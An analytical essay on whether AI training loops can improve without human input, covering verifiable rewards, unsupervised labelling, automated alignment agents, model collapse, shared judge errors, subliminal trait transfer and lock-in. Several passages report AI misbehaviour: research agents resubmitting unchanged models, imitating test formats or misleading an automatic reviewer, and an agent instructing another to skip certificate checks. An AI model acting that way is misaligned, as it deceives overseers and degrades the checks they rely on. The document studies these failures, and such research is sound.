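DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from two simple scores. One was for a correct final answer to a maths problem or code that passed its tests, and the other was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not use a reward model for these tasks, partly because R1-Zero might learn to exploit it.

For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and the wrong ones get about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

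DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. No rater had judged its answers, but people had written the problems, reference answers and tests, sometimes with mistakes. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek began training the released model, R1, by fine-tuning on several thousand readable examples. It later used reward models to score helpfulness and harmlessness, which no simple rule could check.

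Later research suggests training with verifiable rewards may add less new ability than its gains imply. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that a pretrained model, given enough attempts at each problem, can solve as many problems as the version trained with verifiable rewards, or more. This suggests the training mostly makes a model more reliable at producing answers it could already produce occasionally.

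### Labels drawn from the model itself

If a pretrained model already has this much latent knowledge, it might not need to be given the correct answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) tested this with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to the model.

Suppose the task is to mark claims as true or false. ICM gives a set of labels D the score

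U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is the *mutual predictability* of the labels. The program hides each label in turn, shows the model all the others, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. P(D) is the sum of these logarithms. It is high when the labels follow a single idea that the model recognises, such as "this calculation is correct". I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both marked true. The weight α usually started at 50.

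In an invented example, two sums each have two proposed answers, one right and one wrong. If the labels are correct and the model gives each hidden label a probability of 90%, the score is 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21. If the labels are arbitrary and the model can only guess, the score is 50 × 4 × ln 0.5, or about −139. But marking all four answers true makes the labels very easy to predict. If the model gives each a probability of 99%, they lose only 2 points for predictability and 4 for contradictions (the formula counts each pair in both orders). The score is then −6, so this useless labelling scores higher than the correct one. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so they added a step to remove them.

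Trying every possible labelling of 2,000 claims is impossible, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Label a few examples, usually eight, at random.
2. Pick another example, favouring unlabelled ones that could contradict an existing label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent combination and keep the one with the highest score.
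4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, keep it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and gradually falls.

At first, the search accepts a five-point drop 61% of the time, which helps it escape a bad start. Once T falls to 1, it accepts such a drop less than 1% of the time. The search can also return to examples it has already labelled. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

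They then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels and measured the models' accuracy on new items. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. In the version of GSM8K used here, the model judges solutions to school maths problems. In Alpaca, it chooses which of two chatbot answers is more helpful and harmless.

| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
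| GSM8K | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (one person per item) |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (correct answers) |

ICM came within about a point of training on correct answers. The TruthfulQA result suggests that the model could separate what is true from what people often say. On Alpaca, the model's own labels predicted the majority vote of four people better than individual raters' labels did. The test treated that vote as the correct answer, so people still defined what was right. Labels from GPT-4o, the usual kind of AI feedback, were about as good as one rater's.

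In the author-gender task, the model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. Wen and colleagues chose this task because models are far better at it than people. On 100 test pairs, five annotators were right about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for ICM. The annotators' labels never contradicted each other, so consistent labels can still be inaccurate. The model probably did better because its pretraining data included an enormous amount of human writing, some of it by people who mentioned their gender.

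ICM's remaining mistakes may be difficult for the model to notice. When Wen and colleagues put labeled examples in a model's prompt, ICM's labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding. The weak-to-strong experiment on science questions found the reverse, with students learning more from labels with random errors than from labels with their teacher's errors. Those students were fine-tuned rather than prompted, but a label that fits the model's understanding is a poor way to correct it.

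Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on Anthropic's production-quality human labels, then used each to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained with the model's labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better on problems with definite answers. So the human labels seem to have helped most in subjects where answer keys and tests can most easily replace human raters.

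Another Anthropic reward model judged that comparison, so the tie may partly reflect how that model scores responses. In a direct test of the two reward models, with 5,000 pairs each, the human-supervised one was more accurate on average. On two difficult sets it reached 66% accuracy, while most of the other models were close to guessing. The unsupervised model beat one trained on only 512 human labels by six points.

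### What a model cannot work out for itself

Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make ICM fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and they labeled that one as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance.

The model could easily recognise the word "sun", but nothing in the poems or its training indicated that this reader cared about it. Labels based on vivid imagery or regular rhyme would have been just as coherent. More computing power or a more intelligent model would not have helped, because the missing fact was this particular reader's preference.

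People may need to supply very little of this information. A single sentence, "I like poems about the sun", would have solved the task. Ten labelled pairs would also have helped a great deal, since a rule unrelated to the sun has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. The experiment supports the claim that people have information that substitutes lack, but doesn't show that training needs thousands of raters. It also assumes that people know what they want and can state it, but the rater who scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 had no stable preference to report.

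A more troubling failure occurs when the model finds a coherent idea that isn't the one its developers wanted. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of getting labels from Llama models without supervision. It didn't test ICM, but it included a method that needs less computation and produces labels of similar accuracy.

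In one test, maths problems included a note that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points, while extra punctuation lowered it by less than five. Another test was to sort political statements by whether they were factually correct. Nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead, apparently because that feature was more prominent to the models.

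A developer might never notice this kind of failure, because these methods are most useful when nobody has the right answers to measure their accuracy against. Checking a few hundred labels by hand would expose a model that had sorted statements by party rather than by truth, if the checker could tell which statements were true.

### The argument that people are the bottleneck

Some researchers argue that even if people can contribute something, waiting for them isn't worthwhile. Yang and colleagues argue for automating the whole improvement process because expert labels are scarce and expensive, and because supervision limited by human intelligence may stop models from becoming better than people. The second reason is less convincing, because the weak-to-strong experiments showed that a model can sometimes outperform the weaker model that supervised it.

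Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, then let an agent work on it for one night. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, the agent found adjustments he had missed, including some that affected each other. He concluded that researchers trust their intuition too much and should remove themselves from the process wherever an objective measure exists.

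Anthropic has applied this reasoning to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) describes alignment research as "bottlenecked by human researchers" and reports that its agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model with a weaker one's supervision. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that people's only meaningful role in the study was to propose the research directions.

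*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could correct ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt, and shared their results.

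Each fault had three to five tests. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training closed on each test, then combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents couldn't succeed by ignoring a test. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

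For every fault, the leading method improved on the original model in an additional test that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on larger models. But when agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. The results therefore depended heavily on which tests people had chosen.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

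Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct contest, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts per fault, while people submitted about four ideas per fault. If both groups had drawn methods from the same bell curve of quality, the best of 150 would be expected to lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only about one. Being able to make more attempts is a real advantage for agents, which cost about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the researchers, but it is little evidence of who has better ideas.

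In a further test, 30 runs started from a human idea and 30 from a direction that the agents chose. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that agents may not need a person to choose their starting point on such problems. However, the agents in both groups had read the same human research. Of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% built on a technique that Wei and colleagues published in 2023.

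Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the automatic reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pursues high scores more persistently could be harder to catch.

### When agents keep to a failing plan

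Agents can make many attempts when each one produces a score within an hour. In the first section's tests on two unpublished papers, research without such a score was much harder for them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines the agents' logs to find out why.

The papers' original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them quickly. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the rest of the week arguing that no solution of that kind existed. Its human reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

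AI reviewers then criticized the research. Across 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised the objections that the human experts later found most serious, but listed them among minor complaints. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although each still had more than half of its budget for running the AI model. A repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same problems.

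Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected anything, since both papers were bad. The instructions also required a paper, which may have discouraged the agents from admitting failure. The researchers asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly, but no person criticised the research itself during the runs, so the tests don't show whether human criticism would have changed what the agents did. They do show that an automatic critic isn't enough if the system it criticises can't tell which objection should make it start again.

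*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) provides a larger but less direct comparison. In 456 automated research attempts based on 152 leading conference papers, agents often didn't make the same key decisions as the human researchers. This shows that people and agents aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show who chose better, because a different decision isn't necessarily a worse one.

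### Goals that are hard to measure

Karpathy limits his advice to tasks that have objective measures, and thinks models' gains on those tasks won't transfer smoothly to other work. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he told an interviewer. His critics mostly accept that people can leave the loop when there is a good measure, but they argue that the most important questions in alignment don't have one.

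*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, develops this reply. It focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well when it has the power to do serious harm. Nobody can safely test this directly, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence.

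Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. All three will miss it once in 1,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they all miss the same models. Using agents built from the same model may make shared errors more common, and a person who wrongly assumes the tests are independent will be far too confident in the result.

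This argument doesn't support a return to ordinary ratings. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to make matters worse, because it favours the mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice. They see two possible ways forward. One is scalable oversight, such as splitting a judgement into parts that people can check. The other is to train models on easier tasks with known answers and hope that what they learn carries over to the hard ones.

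Canavan and colleagues tested a simple form of the second approach. They trained a detector on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to identify malicious computer commands without giving it any examples of them. With a large Llama model, the detector ranked a malicious sequence of commands as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time, but with a smaller model the figure was only 67%. When used to judge the accuracy of political statements, the same approach sorted them by political leaning.

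## How errors become fixed when nothing outside the loop corrects them

An automated substitute for a human rater may make fewer mistakes in one round of training but still do worse over many rounds, because each model's outputs and judgements help train the next. The argument for preservation is that a loop without an independent check keeps some of its errors or multiplies them. Whether this happens depends on how fast the loop adds errors and how well anything in it removes them.

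### A simple model of errors over many rounds

As an illustration, let e be the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Each round of training adds errors at a rate a and removes a share c of those already present, so

e(next) = (1 − c)e + a.

The error rate, e, stops changing when the errors removed each round, c × e, equal the errors added, a. It therefore settles at a/c. If a = 1% and each round removes 20% of existing errors (c = 20%), the rate settles at 5%. If each round removes only 2%, it settles at 50%.

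The table starts from a model with no errors and adds 1% per round.

| Rounds | c = 20% | c = 2% | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4% | 2.9% | 3% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 30 | 5.0% | 22.7% | 30% |

After three rounds, a good check and no check give nearly the same result, so a company that tried a closed loop for a few rounds could easily conclude that it was safe.

Real loops have a different c for each kind of error, and c = 0 for any kind that the check can't detect. Suppose the check removes 20% of detectable errors each round, but a tenth of new errors are undetectable. The detectable errors level off at 4.5%. The undetectable ones grow by 0.1 percentage points per round and reach the same level after 45 rounds. An audit that uses the same check would still measure an error rate of 4.5%.

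Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a limit of the same form for models that train partly on labels from earlier versions. Let m be the number of new human labels in each round, k the number of new model labels, and δ the most by which a model's bias can differ from that of its training data. The model's bias then never differs from that of the human data by more than

δ × (m + k) / m.

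The share of new labels that people supply takes the place of c in the formula. If people supply 20 of every 100 new labels, the limit is 5δ, and if they supply two, it is 50δ. If they supply none, the formula gives no limit.

The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its labels. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of female healthcare workers in which nothing shows whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse, and two-thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the likelier label will label every new photo "nurse". If there are as many new photos as old ones, 83% of the labels in the combined dataset will be "nurse". A model that labels two-thirds of the new photos "nurse" at random would keep the original proportion, but it would be right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the model that always picks "nurse".

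In experiments, gender bias grew rapidly in a system that labelled people's roles in images, and a text generator became more toxic and repetitive. Bias stayed stable in a simpler image-classification test, as the theory predicted.

Removing people from a loop doesn't necessarily reduce c to zero. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as a process that runs without continuous human supervision, but their definition allows outside verifiers.

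### Losing information by training on model output

A model that trains on another model's text can learn only what that text contains. Suppose one essay in 1,000 explains why the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere, and a company trains each new model on 1,000 essays by the previous one. The chance that a batch contains no such explanation is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens and the explanation appears nowhere else in the loop, no later model can recover it.

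*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of degradation *model collapse*. Rare cases disappear first, and later models produce less and less variety. Shumailov and colleagues proved that in an idealised loop, where each model perfectly learns a fixed-size sample from the last one, a single item eventually replaces all the others. Each item's chance of doing so equals its share of the original data, whether or not it is correct. If 60% of the original essays attribute the seasons to the Earth's tilt and 40% to its distance from the sun, the loop has a 40% chance of ending with only the incorrect distance explanation.

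That end point may be very far off. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculates that the time before a word disappears from the loop is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original text. For a bell curve, the spread shrinks to zero after about as many rounds as there are examples in each round, so with a million examples it would take about a million rounds. Companies have reason to worry about losing rare facts much sooner than about total collapse.

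Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each later version on text generated by the one before. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model has to choose from at each point, so lower is better. The version trained on real articles scored 34. When later rounds included no original articles, the score rose by 20 to 28 points. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

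In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that developers usually keep their old data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Later models got worse when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but did as well as the first or better when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. The original stories had come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the data that kept the loop stable had to come from outside it, but not necessarily from humans.

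They explain the difference with a linear model, which predicts a number by adding up weighted inputs. Each round adds random noise to the data. If new data replace old, the noise from every round accumulates in full, and the expected squared error after n rounds is n times the first model's. If the data accumulate, round i contributes only 1/i of the dataset, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total is

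1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

This result depends on the noise being random. If each round instead adds an error of the same size in the same direction, the errors add up before they are squared. With accumulated data, the total error after n rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times the first model's, a sum that grows without limit as n increases. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider only random noise, but their formula also gives the table's figures for systematic errors. The table shows squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

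| Rounds | Random errors, data replaced | Random errors, data kept | Systematic errors, data replaced | Systematic errors, data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.5 | 100 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.6 | 10,000 | 27 |

Keeping the original data therefore almost solves random error but only slows the growth of systematic error, because the original data make up a shrinking share of the total. A steady supply of fresh data also caps systematic error, as in Taori and Hashimoto's formula, but doesn't bring it to zero. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds this mathematically for image generators. Even when every round includes fresh real images, a single built-in error, from cutting the generating process short, progressively moves the model away from the real data.

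Later reviews disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it, while *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that many studies have found bounded errors when developers keep the original data. Both can be right, since a model can get worse without its error growing forever. For example, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that their image models slowly got worse even when the training data included all the original photos of faces, and stopped producing details such as glasses.

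*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises the conditions that matter: the quality of the first model, the share of real data developers keep, and how the size of the training set changes. Repeated training can be stable by itself. In the simple networks studied in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, successive generations can settle on a structured dataset, though that dataset could still be wrong.

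### When a system judges its own work

Developers usually filter a model's output before training on it, which makes the filter the main source of correction. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a loop in which a verifier discards poor examples. Filtering improves the model at first by reducing random variation. But over many rounds the model converges on the verifier's knowledge, so a biased verifier draws it away from the truth.

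A model has no more knowledge when it judges its work than when it produced it. In one common method, the model answers each question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the majority. The method needs no answer key, and it can work because correct answers often match each other while wrong ones vary.

Suppose that a model gives one answer to each of 100 questions in 60% of attempts and another in the remaining 40%, and that exactly one of the two is correct. The more common answer is correct on 70 questions and wrong on 30, so the model's average accuracy starts at 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%, or 54%. Rewarding the majority answer eventually makes the model give it every time, which raises accuracy to 70%. But on the other 30 questions, the model used to be right 40% of the time and is now never right. Because its attempts now all agree, comparing them can no longer reveal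 these errors.

Longer training can also destroy the improvement. In 2025, Shafayat and colleagues tested majority voting in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* At first, their model improved at maths about as much as one trained on correct answers. Later its accuracy collapsed while its reward stayed high, because it had learned to give the same final answer to every question. This earns a perfect score for agreement, much like the labelling in the last section that marked every claim true.

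Stopping training early avoided the collapse. So did taking the majority answers from a fixed earlier version of the model, since those labels couldn't change as the model changed. They still include the earlier version's wrong majority answers, so they prevent the drift but not the 30 errors in the example.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that found a similar drift in other loops. In one, a model that set problems and a model that solved them increasingly agreed on wrong answers. In the other, a model's code reviews became more favourable as the code got worse.

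The best reply is that developers can check a model's output against outside evidence. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and found the strongest results where the checks were strongest. Proof checkers ranked highest and a model's unaided opinion of itself ranked lowest. They report that without outside feedback, language models largely can't correct their own reasoning and can change right answers to wrong ones. Nearly all the new systems in their survey that criticise and revise their own output use some external signal, such as running the code or looking up a source.

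In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model write code to free up storage in a simulated network of computers. They ran the code, kept only the attempts that freed space, and retrained the model on those. Each round also included 500 older human-written examples to stop the model from forgetting other skills. In separate tests, one series of models freed about 5.2 gigabytes per run before retraining, 18.1 after the first retraining, and 25.6 by the thirteenth version.

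Dodgson and colleagues say that this design makes it impossible to exploit a substitute for the real goal, but that is true only if the real goal is more storage. A script that deletes somebody's family photos also frees space, and running the code will never mark the deletion as a mistake. For this kind of error, c is still zero, even though the measurement is accurate and the model can't tamper with it.

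### Errors that models share

A company could use a different model as the judge, but this helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the errors it wouldn't make itself and none of those it would. If it shares 20% of the system's errors, c is 0.9 × 80%, or 72%. If it shares 80% of them, c falls to 18%, and all the shared errors remain however many rounds the company runs.

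Goel and colleagues measured this overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Take two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 1%, for a total of 65%. If they actually agree on 85%, they have covered (85 − 65) / (100 − 65), or about 57%, of the distance from unrelated mistakes to complete agreement. (The full measure also takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option.)

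Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. They also found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, replacing a weak judge with a stronger one may catch more errors overall, but a larger share of the errors it misses may be ones that no available model can catch.

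A model can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The original model named owls as its favourite animal about 12% of the time, and the fine-tuned copy did so more than 60% of the time. In another test, the researchers made a model malicious by training it on insecure code, then had it write the numbers. A copy fine-tuned on these numbers gave misaligned answers to some unrelated questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

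Inspecting the data is a poor check on this kind of transfer, because a person who read the sequences would find nothing to object to. Cloud and colleagues show mathematically that when two networks start with the same internal numbers, training one on the other's outputs, on any subject, moves its internal numbers towards the other's. The effect should therefore be weaker between networks that start differently, and in their experiments it mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models. This means a company that trains a new base model from scratch is much less exposed than one that repeatedly fine-tunes the same base model on its own output.

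### When a correct score is not enough

Verifiable rewards avoid the problem of a biased judge, but they don't guarantee stable training. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes work at Meta in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to solve programming problems. Each program scored 1 if it passed its tests and 0 if it failed. In one run, the pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, although the problems and the scoring hadn't changed.

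Lin interprets this as over-optimisation, in which training first strengthened useful habits, then narrowed the model to a few brittle patterns and overwrote its broader knowledge of programming. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't stop the collapse. In a series of three runs, it seemed to hinder recovery because each new run started from a damaged model and the penalty kept it close to that model.

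But this differs from the usual over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls, because here the score itself fell. That suggests an unstable training method as much as a problem with closed loops, and Lin mainly used basic reinforcement learning without several common safeguards. Switching to the group-average method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero gave better final results, but the score still dropped about as much within each run.

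The dramatic run is also a single example. In 47 much shorter runs of 20 steps each, the pass rate peaked at 34% on average and ended at 17%. The measurements vary a lot. After five consecutive short runs, the model passed 12% of one set of unseen Python problems and 42% of another. Only a small pilot with one other model family showed the same pattern.

Recovery was simple when Lin acted in time. Training for another 20 steps from the version saved at step 50 ended with a pass rate of 81%, while training from the version saved at step 150, after the collapse, ended at zero. With a rule that stopped each run soon after its expected peak and carried forward the best version, the pass rate after ten runs was 22%, compared with 12% without the rule. On average, though, more than three-quarters of the decline in a short run came in a single step, so a company that checked only at the end of each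 run would have noticed the decline too late.

### The weakness that self-play left in Go programs

Go is a harder test of the premise because its score is accurate and its training is stable. KataGo, an open-source program, learned mainly by playing against itself, much as AlphaGo Zero did, and became far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. Amateurs could easily beat this opponent, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

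The opponent's main method was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surround it. KataGo didn't treat the stones as endangered until it was too late to save them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during play.

Millions of games of self-play hadn't removed the weakness, even though under the rules of Go the program would have lost whenever an opponent exploited it. Both sides in those games used the same network. If it misjudged ring-shaped groups, the side that could have attacked one had no reason to try, so the games rarely exposed the mistake. The rules determined who won, but the program's own moves determined which positions came up. A training loop can therefore keep an error even when every result is scored correctly, if the system chooses which situations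 it trains on.

Later training only partly fixed the problem. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trick, training repeatedly against new attackers, and switching to a different kind of network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most games against every defended program, usually with another version of the ring.

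This evidence supports independent checks more clearly than human checks. People decided to look for a weakness, designed the search and explained the result, but a program found the winning strategy, which ordinary human play had failed to expose for years. The important difference was that the program was trying to make KataGo lose rather than to play good Go.

### Lock-in compared with a collapse that people can see

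A collapse like the one in Lin's experiment is damaging but easy to recognise, because the program stops passing its tests. The developer then restores an earlier version. Shafayat and colleagues' model was harder to monitor because its reward stayed high, but a few questions with known answers would have revealed the collapse. Companies save versions of a model during training, so neither kind of collapse has to be permanent.

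Errors can become locked in while a system performs well or even improves, and people have little reason to restore an earlier version of a system that appears to be getting better. In the invented example, the wrong majority answers stay wrong while average accuracy rises by 16 points. KataGo kept its weakness while becoming the strongest Go player in the world.

Pu and colleagues describe a test that is closer to current AI development. One agent improved a second agent by rewriting its instructions, and could also rewrite its own procedure for doing so. The tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which programs normally reject because nobody else vouches for them. To complete the tasks, the first agent told the second to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks.

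The researchers then continued the process on a clean set of tasks, but the instruction survived, probably because code that skips the check still works. Testing whether the code works therefore gives the agent no reason to remove the instruction. More training on good data doesn't correct an error unless the data penalise it.

In that case, a person who read the instructions could have deleted the offending line in seconds. A mistake in a model's internal numbers is harder to remove, and the developer may have no clean version to restore. If the error arose in the fifth round, the developer can go back to the fourth version. But if the error came from the pretraining text, such as the belief that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the sun, every saved version has it. The pretraining text for a new model may contain even more copies of the error, some from older models and some from people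 who learned it from a chatbot.

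## How errors become fixed with people still in the loop

Keeping people in a training loop doesn't guarantee an independent check. If a company's 100 raters all learned about the seasons from last year's chatbot, their ratings will pass its errors on to this year's model.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could happen to a whole population. People learn from a chatbot, and developers train the chatbot on what people write and prefer. Users treat the chatbot's answers as a second opinion and developers treat users' feedback as fresh evidence, although the answers and the feedback partly repeat each other. Each time a belief passes through this loop, everyone becomes more confident in it without learning anything new.

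In the equations, one chatbot and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number μ. At every step, each takes a new measurement, which is noisy but unbiased. Each has a *private estimate*, the average of their own measurements, and an *aggregate belief*, which also accounts for what they hear. They share only the aggregate belief.

The equations express confidence as *precision*, which is one divided by the variance. If a single measurement has a precision of 1, the average of t measurements has a precision of t. The precision of the aggregate belief of participant i is

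q_i = p_i + the sum of w_ij × q_j over all other participants j.

Here p_i is the precision of i's private estimate, q_j is the precision of j's aggregate belief at the previous step, and w_ij is the weight that i gives to j. The aggregate belief is an average of the private estimate and the others' beliefs, weighted by the same amounts. This would be the correct way to combine them if they all came from separate evidence.

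The weights form the *trust matrix*. A weight of 0 means that i ignores j, and a weight of 1 means that i takes j's confidence at face value. With three users, the matrix looks like this.

| Weight given by | To the chatbot | To user 1 | To user 2 | To user 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

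The symbol λ₁ stands for how strongly training moves the chatbot towards each user's belief, and λ₂ for how much each user trusts the chatbot. The users don't talk to one another, so the other entries are zero. Whether confidence feeds on itself depends on a threshold:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

With 100 users, N is 101. If both trust values are 0.1, the left side is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly on the threshold. If all the users become one unit more confident in some belief, the chatbot's confidence rises by 100 × 0.1, or 10 units. Each user gives that rise a weight of 0.1, so their own confidence goes up by another unit, because they count the original increase as new evidence.

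If both trust values are 0.11, the left side is 1.21, and each unit comes back as 1.21 units. One unit grows to 6.7 units after 10 round trips and to about 13,800 after 50. Each round trip takes two steps, so over those 50 trips a user's own measurements add only 100 units.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that beliefs converge on the true value with probability zero above the threshold and probability one on or below it, although on the threshold people become more confident than the evidence justifies. In each of 15 simulated runs with the left side at 1.1, the group settled on a wrong value.

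The theorem seems to contain a misprint. It uses the symbol for the private estimates, but the proof in the appendix concerns the aggregate beliefs. The private estimates always approach the truth, because they are averages of more and more unbiased measurements. So even above the threshold, users who disregarded everything the chatbot had told them and relied only on their own measurements would eventually get the right answer.

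### How wrong the group ends up, and what could stop it

In the theorem, "wrong" means only that the belief isn't exactly right. Qiu and colleagues don't calculate the size of the error, but their equations imply that it can be small. With 100 users and both trust values at 0.11, each round of measurements counts for about 9% less than the round before, because earlier measurements have had more time to circulate. The final belief is about as good as an average of 21 rounds, however long the users keep measuring. Its typical error is about 3% of the error in a single measurement.

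The loop does more damage when early evidence is worse than later evidence. In the same example, the first 20 rounds permanently keep about 85% of the weight in the group's belief. If those measurements were all 10 units too high and every later one was accurate, the group's belief would stay about 8.5 units too high, while a plain average would gradually approach the truth.

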